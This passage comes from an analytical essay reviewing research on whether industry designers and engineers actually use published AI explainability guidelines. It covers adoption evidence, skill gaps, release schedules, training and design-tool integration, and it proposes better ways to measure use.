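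The study included no engineers or data scientists, although participants said that some of these colleagues also used the guidebook. It also relies on participants' memories, and the researchers didn't check the finished products. These limitations cast little doubt on the range of uses that participants described. Enthusiastic readers can teach a publisher a lot about improving a guidebook, but they aren't typical designers.

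Subramonyam and colleagues' sample was better suited to judging how common guideline use is. Their 21 practitioners, also from 14 organisations, were eligible if they built AI components for products with users, whether or not they had read any guidelines. The interviewers asked whether and how they referred to published guidelines, but the findings are about how designers and engineers work together, not how many of them had consulted a guideline.

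The study suggests two reasons a practitioner might read a guideline but not apply it. Before the interviews, the researchers collected advice from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other industry sources and reduced it to 249 guidelines. These covered what a team should do, but not how designers and engineers should do it together. They also recommended starting from users' needs, but the interviews showed that researchers at large companies often develop an AI capability first and then look for a product to put it in. A designer who joins at that point may agree with the recommendation but have no chance to follow it.

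### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (August 2026), offers the strongest argument that use has grown, but it covers much more than guidelines for explanation. Responsible AI also includes fairness, privacy, safety and accountability, so a company that tests its models for bias counts towards the trend even if its products offer no explanations.

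The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched several databases and followed citations until they found nothing new. This produced 161 studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Only three papers observed people at work through contextual inquiry, and only two included controlled experiments. Most of the evidence is therefore what practitioners say they do.

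In earlier studies, researchers often showed participants a tool and asked for their opinion, and many participants had never used or heard of such tools. Since 2023, many participants have said they already use toolkits and guidelines and have adapted them to their own work. Deng and colleagues' examples include open-source toolkits for checking fairness or explaining a model, standard documents that describe models and data, and fairness checklists that data scientists and product managers rewrote to fit their existing processes.

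The trend is plausible, since regulation and company policies have given teams more reason to use these resources. But the evidence for it, especially for guidelines, can reflect how researchers chose their participants. The review's first example of practitioners adopting a guideline is the study of Google's guidebook, which recruited only people who had used the guidebook. If an older study had given a new tool to people who had never seen it, comparing the two would show use rising from zero to 100%, even if designers' habits hadn't changed.

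The number of studies has also grown. Of the review's 161 papers, 107 date from 2023 or later, so a reviewer would find more reports of use even if the share of teams using the resources had stayed the same.

Interviewing the same people twice avoids some of these problems. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Vaast of 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023. By the second interview, they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. This is good evidence about attitudes, but designers can take the issue seriously without using guidelines.

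Other recent work is more pessimistic. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) states that people in industry rarely use AI ethics toolkits and guidelines, partly because academics create many of them without advice from industry. The paper is one of the 161 in the review, but it bases this statement on earlier research, not its own count. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, likewise find that practitioners' adoption of ethics principles has lagged behind the theory. They blame abstract language, poor accessibility and too little practical guidance. Both papers present a new tool, so their authors had some reason to emphasise the failure of existing ones.

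The two accounts may be compatible. If the share of teams using a guideline rose from 5% to 15%, one researcher could report that use had tripled and another that most teams still did not use it. Without the percentages, readers can't tell whether the researchers disagree about the facts or describe the same facts differently.

Companies that adopt guidelines may still fail to apply them. More than 100 papers in the review report that toolkits, policies and guidelines are too abstract for development work. In one of these, Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, organisations were still struggling to apply guidelines from major technology companies, largely because the guidelines didn't match their stages of development. An executive could therefore truthfully report that a company has adopted guidelines its designers have not yet used.

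The findings may not hold for newer products or for other parts of the world. Most of the studies concern models that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues consider generative AI substantially under-studied. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, also notes that researchers have paid little attention to practitioners' views on explaining language systems. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. A team building an agent in late 2026 will find very little evidence about what comparable teams consult.

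### Formal requirements but no standard explanation

The review reports similar progress in explainability work. In studies before 2022, practitioners usually improvised. For example, Hong and colleagues' 22 interviewees, all experienced in explaining models, often had to invent their own methods. Studies since 2023 describe companies that set explicit goals for transparency and run internal audits. In healthcare and finance, more practitioners are now explicitly responsible for designing explanations with experts in the field. UX practitioners and programme managers often coordinate this work.

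For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) studied 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, and concluded that there are no standard practices for meeting end users' explanation needs. Deng and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as evidence that practitioners have formal requirements and practices for explaining models.

In the paper's table of practices, seven of the 14 practitioners defined explainability with end users in mind, but five of those seven had no standard practice for it. Of the other two, one built custom explanations and one relied on plain language and on showing how features relate. The two practitioners listed as using SHAP or LIME were explaining models to engineers and other technical staff. Elsewhere, the paper reports that two practitioners listed as having "no standard practice" also use SHAP, so the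 label doesn't mean that they did nothing.

Explainability requirements were more formal than the practices for meeting them. Four practitioners described explainability as a legal or regulatory requirement, and others received requests from clients or had to meet internal standards. A company can therefore require its product to explain decisions, set a deadline and put someone in charge, while that person still works out each explanation from scratch. The work has become more official, as the review says, but the people doing it may not have found Microsoft's patterns or the XAI Question Bank.

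Habiba and colleagues' tables list plots, statistical tools and meetings with clients, but no published design guidelines or pattern libraries. This only weakly suggests that such resources go unused, because most of the participants were data scientists and none had a UX role. Designers at the same companies might have given different answers.

### Usage figures and product audits

None of these studies gives the share of designers or product teams that use the guidelines and patterns from Google, Microsoft or IBM. Interviews with people who use a resource can't show how common its use is, and the studies with broader samples covered other topics.

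The companies may have usage figures. They can count web page visits and workshop kit downloads, but a download shows at most that somebody consulted the material. IBM could learn more about Carbon's use by searching its products' code for the AI label, but it would have to read the text behind each label to find out whether the product explained anything.

Google PAIR publishes case studies by teams that have built products using its advice. These are useful examples and show that some teams do apply it. But teams that succeeded are more likely to write a case study than teams that tried the advice and gave up.

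An audit that recorded which guidelines each shipped product in a sample follows would avoid relying on memory and goodwill. None of the studies above uses such an audit to trace a guideline's influence. The closest is Microsoft's test of its 18 guidelines on popular products. Where a guideline applied, participants judged that the product followed it in 46% of responses.

Microsoft ran that test before it published the guidelines, so the products' designers couldn't have been following the finished list. They may have known some of the older advice that went into it, or just had good sense. An audit that found 50% compliance today would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had read the guidelines. Repeating the test on current products would show whether practice had changed since 2019, but finding out why would take more work, because designers also copy each other's products.

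### How to measure use

A study of use should start from product teams in general and then find out which of them use a resource. A workable version could go like this:

1. List companies' teams that have released an AI feature in the past year, and draw 200 at random. Include start-ups and teams outside the US and Europe. Describe the study as being about how teams design AI features, because an invitation that mentions guidelines will appeal most to people who like them.
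2. Ask a designer, an engineer and a product manager from each team, separately, what they consulted when they last had to explain an output. Then show them a list of published resources, along with any in-house playbooks and one resource that doesn't exist.
3. Ask for something that backs up each answer, such as a worksheet, a development ticket or an early mock-up with notes.
4. Follow the teams until their next release. Record which explanations they planned, which they dropped and who made the decision.
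5. Have evaluators score the released screens against fixed criteria, without knowing which teams used what.
6. Report each meaning of "used" separately, always as a share of all the teams in the study.

The made-up resource shows how many people claim to know something because it sounds familiar. Suppose 70% of designers say they have heard of the real library, and 15% say they have heard of the made-up one. If 15% of the designers who haven't heard of the real library also say they have, true awareness is (70 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15), or about 65%.

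With 200 teams, the study would measure common behaviour fairly precisely. If 15% of the teams had applied the library, the true figure for all teams would probably lie between 10% and 20%. With 21 teams, the same result would give a range of roughly 0% to 30%.

It would be much harder to show that the library made a difference. Suppose 30 of the 50 teams that used it (60%) released a feature that explains its decisions, compared with 75 of the 150 teams that didn't (50%). The difference is ten points, but with groups of this size the true difference could be anywhere from about −6 to 26 points. Teams that open a pattern library probably care more about explanations to begin with, so even if the difference were clear, the library might not be the cause.

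A large company could address that last problem with an experiment. It could randomly assign half of its product teams to a workshop on the library now and the other half to the same workshop in six months, then compare what the two groups release in the meantime. Some designers would pass the material on to colleagues in the other group, which would make the library look less effective than it is. The evaluators would also need to test the explanations on users, since the library could lead teams to release more explanations that are still bad.

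Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows teams over time, but they also note how hard it is for outsiders to get access. Companies are reluctant to let researchers watch them develop an unreleased product. A design lead inside the company already has access, and can learn something useful in a few days by asking the teams behind its last ten AI features what they consulted and looking at the screens. If most of the teams had never heard of the company's playbook, the lead should start by telling them about it. If most had used it but only two of the screens explain anything, the lead should ask why the other eight don't.

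## Skill gaps, time limits and ways to reduce them

A team can know its company's guidelines well and still release a product without useful explanations. In 2020, practitioners at IBM blamed missing skills and release schedules for this, and both complaints recur in later research. Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 describe practitioners without enough expertise or training, more than 120 describe companies that give responsible AI low priority, and more than 100 describe resources too abstract to apply.

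These are counts of papers, so they don't show how many teams have each problem, and they cover fairness and privacy as well as explanation. They also can't show which obstacle matters most, because at least half of the papers report more than one. (With 121 papers on expertise and 121 on priority, at least 81 of the 161 must cover both.)

### What designers and engineers don't know

Designers often don't have a practical sense of what AI techniques can do. A research scientist told Subramonyam and colleagues that designers both leave users to do things that an algorithm could safely suggest and expect humanlike features to work "no matter what happens". Such designers may never propose a counterfactual explanation because it sounds impossible, or may design a screen that shows a one-line reason the model can't produce.

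Skill gaps persist with generative AI. Liang and colleagues note that people working on generative products are often unaware of what the models can do, or expect too much of them. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, UX researchers and policy staff found generative systems more opaque than older classifiers. Many of these products also run on another company's model, so designers can't easily ask the people who trained it.

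Engineers also have skill gaps, including in using explanation methods. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of these methods. Eighteen had picked a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten partly because of rigorous research behind it. Fifteen didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good, fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users, and only four had run a user study.

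People who can't judge an explanation may trust it too much. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists who trusted charts from interpretability tools without fully understanding them, and who used the charts to rationalise suspicious model behaviour. For example, if the lender's chart showed that applicants with longer surnames got higher scores, someone who trusted the chart might think up a reason for this instead of checking the data for an error, as they should. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in studies from 2023 to 2025.

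By contrast, *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) describes some practitioners who distrusted explanation tools because the output didn't always make sense, and who avoided the tools when the stakes were high. Across 42 interviews, the paper reports only one practitioner who used explanation techniques in a live product. Avoiding the tools is safer than believing a misleading chart, but it leaves the user without an explanation.

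*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about engineers. Across two experiments, 194 participants in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning designed explanations for a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each participant had about eight hours to write material about the device as a whole and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

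Most participants could use software libraries to produce a technical explanation. They then presented it as if the reader were another developer, which was the most common fault. Many explanations also relied on medical jargon or ignored how a nurse would use the result. The participants had already received 160 minutes of lectures, an 80-minute lab session and two readings on the subject. The teaching included the point that different readers need different things, but was mostly about techniques such as LIME.

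The participants were students who had no designer to ask. Many industry teams have no designer either. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) finds that typical software teams often lack the skills that explainability requires.

### How teams share technical detail

A team with both a designer and an engineer still has to combine what they know, and the published guidelines don't show how. Subramonyam and colleagues gathered 280 guidelines from industry sources, then removed or merged similar ones to leave 249. Of these, 89 concerned users' needs and expectations, 65 the interface, 61 the model and 34 the training data.

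Many of these guidelines require more than one profession to follow. To explain an uncertain output, for instance, the designer has to know what the model returns and how it fails. The guidelines call for the explanation but don't describe how the designer gets that information from the engineer, or how the two settle disagreements about it. The researchers therefore used the guidelines to write interview questions about who does each task and how.

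The 21 interviews lasted about an hour each. The participants were designers, engineers, data scientists, research scientists and managers with an average of 3.7 years of experience working on AI products. Each described one AI application they had helped to build, how they had worked with people in other roles and what they had argued about.

Software companies usually separate design from engineering. The designer specifies the screens, the engineer builds to the specification, and neither needs to see the details of the other's work. This "separation of concerns" works for a to-do list app, because the designer can specify everything the app will do, but it fails when an app's behaviour depends on a model and its training data.

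At one company, an AI team created categories for media content and asked a designer to fit them into a voice assistant. The categories meant little to users, and changing them took extensive rework and feedback to retrain the model. At another company, an engineer received a detailed design document and called it "garbage" because it didn't reflect how anyone could build the software.

Teams that worked well together deliberately broke the separation by sharing rough working material that their professions normally keep to themselves. The researchers call this material "leaky abstractions". The examples below come from the interviews, and the last column applies them to explanations.

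| Who shares it | What they share | How it can help with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Videos of users testing the product | The engineer sees which outputs confuse people. |
| Designer | A storyboard of the intended interaction | The engineer can suggest a reason the model is able to give. |
| Engineer | A spreadsheet of raw model outputs | The designer writes for real cases, including awkward ones. |
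| Engineer | Notes on a screen sketch about what the model receives and returns | The designer knows which facts the screen can state. |

One designer wanted to tell users why an app had recommended a certain food. A data scientist wrote out and explained the equations and showed how the weights were set. They then discussed what they still needed to learn from users. The designer learned which reasons for the recommendation would be true, information that no pattern library could have supplied.

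These teams also put off settling the details of the screen or the model until they had tried rough versions of both. This isn't always practical. An engineer complained that designers want to join early but are busy when invited, and a manager thought it absurd to stop research until somebody had found a user need. The evidence for leaky abstractions is people's accounts of their own projects, with no comparison of the finished products. The researchers also don't know whether material improvised for one project would help on another.

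The idea is still quick enough to try in a morning. The lender's engineers could export 20 real refusals, with each applicant's data, score and feature attributions, and the designer could try to write one sentence that accurately explains each refusal. Any refusal the designer can't explain would show the team what is missing.

### Training, workshops and question lists

Many of the papers reviewed by Deng and colleagues recommend more education, through university courses, company training and mentoring at work. The experiments by Nahar and colleagues suggest that what people are taught matters more than how long they are taught. Their participants got four hours of teaching, more than many companies would give, and still wrote for developers. Watching a nurse try to use a draft for an hour might have helped them more, though nobody has compared the two.

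Short workshop kits fit more easily into a working week. Using the worksheets from Google's guidebook, colleagues can discover in an afternoon that they disagree about who the product is for. A designer can't get a sense of what a model can do that quickly, and probably needs several projects.

A shared list of user questions addresses a more basic problem. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature that the company already builds. The participants had no common idea of what an explanation was, and their requirements were vague, overlapped with fairness and accountability, and were hard to test. A user question such as "Why did the truck warn me just now?" is much easier to design for than a requirement such as "The system shall be explainable."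 The practitioners didn't try a question list, so we don't know how much one would have helped. Even with a list, practitioners would still need to work out which technique can answer each question.

### Why explanations miss the release

The team had good reason to ask whether explanations belonged in its minimum viable product. The software can take an application, score it with the model and display a refusal without giving a reason. If "viable" means that the software runs from start to finish, an explanation will always look optional.

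Teams also tend to build explanations last, so earlier delays cut into the time for them, even when no one has decided they are unimportant. Suppose the lender plans to finish its model in week 7 and release in week 12. The explanation takes three weeks to build and one to test, so it should be ready in week 11. If the model is three weeks late, the team has two weeks to do four weeks of work. It will probably publish "Your application did not meet our criteria" and promise a reason in the next version.

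Deng and colleagues describe time and staffing limits across responsible AI work. Model developers or product teams often set the timetable, and the people checking for problems have time for only a superficial evaluation. Managers resist when the work would delay a launch. Companies assign engineers to the core model first. They employ few people in design and user-facing roles for responsible AI work, and those jobs are often insecure. Some practitioners burn out, and others choose projects with better support.

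*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) cites a 2019 warning from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that companies were developing products too quickly for legal and compliance departments to add explainability to the specifications.

Start-ups struggle most to make their models explainable. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues cite, people in small businesses and start-ups recognised the value of explaining their models but could do little of it because they were under pressure to survive. Larger companies are more likely to have a team for such work. Start-ups have fewer departments between designers and engineers, but Subramonyam and colleagues found that small companies may buy their AI from a supplier, and then neither the designer nor the engineer may know how it works. At one such company, designers read the supplier's raw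 data files and wrote their own labels for users.

More time alone wouldn't solve the problem. Even in sessions devoted to explainability at Daimler Truck, participants drifted towards performance and safety while brainstorming, since they knew how to specify and measure those. A requirement that nobody can measure is easy to drop because nobody can say what the product loses without it.

The lender could therefore write a requirement that states a measurable result, such as "At least nine of 12 people who read the refusal can say what debt ratio they would need." It could also start drafting the refusal in week 2, using made-up outputs, so that only the final checks depend on the finished model. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend building responsible AI work into product reviews and launch decisions, where it is harder to skip than a separate task. A manager could still overrule the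 requirement, but would have to do so openly.

### Putting guidance inside design tools

Putting guidance in the program designers already have open should help those who are short of time. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, surveyed 30 design professionals about a toolkit for thinking about values and harms early in a project. It had a library of eight AI capabilities, such as detecting and forecasting, and 24 cards with questions about values. The toolkit doesn't cover explanations, but the obstacles to adopting it are probably similar to those for explainability guidelines.

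Participants watched two videos of the toolkit and rated it from 1 to 7. They gave it an average of 6.47 for usefulness but 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six of the 30 hesitated because the toolkit was a separate website, so using it meant leaving the programs in which they worked with colleagues. Twenty-one objected to sliders for scoring a design on values such as trust. One couldn't tell a 5 from a 6 and said they "probably would skip it".

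The researchers moved the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers use, and removed the sliders. They had planned to keep it interactive, but designers wanted plain cards they could move around and discuss. Twelve designers then each spent about 45 minutes on a set task using the new version, and many changed their concepts in response to the cards. One designer, whose AI would suggest breaks to stressed students, restructured the idea after deciding that it took away the students' choice.

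Adoption may be even lower than the 5.57 suggests, since people tend to be generous about a tool they have seen in a video. The 12 designers in the second study used the FigJam version because the researchers gave it to them. Nobody has reported how many designers open it on their own, so the study provides better evidence of the obstacle than of whether the tool overcomes it.

Making a resource more convenient won't win over people who see no point in it. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026), in *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow*, surveyed 443 designers about their use of AI tools. Of ten possible barriers, only low usefulness clearly separated users from non-users, with 40.5% of non-users naming it compared with 16.4% of users. This result may not apply to explainability guidelines, because nearly half of the sample worked in Iran and it is easier to persuade designers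 to use a tool that saves time than a guideline that adds work. Publishers should still find out whether designers consider their guidelines inconvenient or not useful before rebuilding them. Designers who doubt that explanations help might be persuaded by a test result from their own product, but not by a plugin.

### AI assistants that apply guidelines

An assistant that checks a screen against guidelines would reduce the time and expertise practitioners need. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) points out that heuristic evaluation suits automation because the evaluator doesn't have to be a user and can work from screenshots.

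Early tests of language models as usability evaluators had mixed results. Platt (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, had GPT-4o apply Nielsen's ten usability heuristics to 30 websites, three times each. The model was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less so about how serious it was. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) found the model better than experts on heuristics about how an interface looks and worse on those about interaction. *Systematic Literature Review of Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Usability Issue Detection* (2025) describes a plugin for the design program Figma that suggests how to make a screen follow guidelines. It also notes that feedback from language models didn't reflect users' needs and experience.

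GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones are probably better at all of these tasks. The harder problem is that an assistant can't check an explanation from a screenshot alone. A screenshot of the expenses tool shows the reason given for holding a claim, but not whether the missing hotel breakdown really caused the hold. An assistant with access to the code and past claims could add the breakdown, rerun the claim and see whether the result changes. That would be far more useful than rereading the screen, but these studies didn't test it.

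Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, tested an AI tool for an earlier step, writing the requirement for an explanation. They drew up a guideline listing ten properties of a good requirement, based on earlier research, interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. The web tool uses a language model to draft the requirement, check it against the guideline and revise it. Six requirements engineers took 23.5% less time with the tool than without it. Eighteen developers then rated both sets of requirements, and their quality ratings did not differ significantly.

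The study had too few participants to rule out a modest change in quality in either direction. The time saved is also small compared with the rest of the work. If the lender spends a day writing the requirement and then four weeks building and testing the explanation, the tool saves about two hours.

### Making resources with the people who will use them

Writing advice with practitioners from the field can make it less abstract. Deng and colleagues found that only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a resource for a particular application, field or stage of development. One team worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which helps people spot possible harms while still prototyping with a language model. Another team designed an impact-assessment template with developers and compliance specialists, who found it usable in their existing process.

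A resource designed with practitioners can still be too general. Hladikova and colleagues designed their ethics tool with people from industry, added a section for self-driving cars and emailed a survey to 40 companies in that field, nine of which responded. The respondents could relate to the tool but found the language too general and wanted precise instructions and examples. People who help design a resource have usually spent hours discussing it, so they may no longer notice what a newcomer can't follow.

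Evidence from finished projects is scarce. A literature review by Balasubramaniam and colleagues found 30 practices for developing explainability requirements, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* quotes its conclusion that most "have not been evaluated in real projects".

### Customers and regulators

Managers make time for explanations when customers ask for them. In two recent studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, explainability work gained support inside companies once customer demand became visible. A designer can make that demand visible by collecting sales enquiries and support tickets in which customers ask for explanations.

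Relying on customer demand for explanations works best for the people who pay. A bank that buys loan software can insist on explanations for its own staff. An applicant the bank refuses isn't the software company's customer and may never learn who made the software, so a company that responds only to demand will provide explanations for the loan officer first.

The law can give people like the applicant some of the influence they lack. Practitioners told researchers that they cite legal risk to get staff and budget, and Deng and colleagues report that some companies created roles and policies before a law took effect. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, people who worked on projects in finance, medicine and résumé matching, where mistakes can have serious consequences, described explainability as a main requirement.

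External requirements can lead teams to provide explanations without making those explanations good. Nahar and colleagues gave the participants in their experiments a policy to follow. In the first experiment, they varied how detailed the policy was and what purpose it gave. Neither made much difference, and many participants ignored the policy. In the second, stricter enforcement led more participants to meet the policy's formal requirements, but most explanations still didn't suit nurses or patients. The practitioners at Daimler Truck couldn't tell what the legal terms required of them, and no lawyer was present.

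### Poor resources, too little training or weak incentives?

People who study these obstacles tend to favour the explanation that matches their remedy. Toolkit designers find that existing toolkits are poor, teachers that developers need teaching, and policy researchers that companies need a push. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that the explanation methods themselves lack clear definitions and agreed tests. They analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% included a user study. (A language model read the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 22 of 25 answers that they checked.)

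| Diagnosis | What should happen if it is the main cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poor resources | Teams given better resources release better explanations. | Designers like the improved resources, but nobody has compared the released products. |
| Too little training | Trained people do well without other help. | Four hours of mostly technical teaching wasn't enough. Teaching about users is untested. |
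| Weak incentives | Enforcement alone improves explanations. | Enforcement improved compliance much more than quality. |
| Weak methods | Skilled teams with time and good guidance still struggle. | Many practitioners can't check an explanation's quality, but this could also be a lack of training. |

The experiments by Nahar and colleagues are the clearest evidence that incentives aren't the only obstacle. Participants had a policy, time set aside for the task and, in the second experiment, a specified reader, yet most still failed. Incentives may still matter in a company, where the same developers might never have started the task. The experiments also didn't test pattern libraries, since participants worked from a policy.

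Fixing one of the causes may help little unless the others are fixed too. As an invented example, suppose a team produces a useful explanation when it makes time for the work, knows how to do it and has usable guidance, and that each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met. Then 12.5% of teams succeed. Raising one of the chances to 90% increases that to only 22.5%, a change that a small study could easily miss, while raising all three increases it to 73%. Three remedies could therefore each look disappointing alone and still be worth doing together.

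A better experiment would combine remedies. Researchers could repeat the eye-screening task and randomly give some participants a lesson based on watching nurses, some a set of patterns with examples, some both and some neither. Nurses and patients would then use the explanations, and the researchers would count how many understood what to do next. If the patterns help only the people who had the lesson, publishing more patterns won't do much for untrained teams. To test the effect of more time, a large company could guarantee some product teams two weeks to work on explanations before launch and compare what they release with other teams' releases.

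A company's own records can help it find out why a product lacks a useful explanation. If nobody proposed one, the team probably didn't know that it was possible or needed. If somebody proposed one and a manager cut it, more training for designers won't help. If the team released one and users misunderstood it, the cause could be the skills, the guidance or the method, and the company has to examine the explanation itself to find out which.

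The remedies can also do harm if they make it too easy for work to look finished. Practitioners in several of the papers reviewed by Deng and colleagues worry that their work is turning into box-ticking. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that, after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws, company personnel departments similarly set up procedures that courts accepted as a sign of good faith, even where little else had changed.

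With a plugin that inserts a panel, an assistant that fills it with fluent text and a release form with the question "Does the product explain its decisions?", a team could fake an explanation in an afternoon without talking to a single user. It would be better to change the release form than to keep the tools awkward, since the designers who turned down the FigJam toolkit's sliders wanted a toolkit that was easier to open, with less scoring and more discussion. If the form required the team to report how many of 12 readers could say what debt ratio they would need, the team would have to find 12 readers and test the explanation on them.
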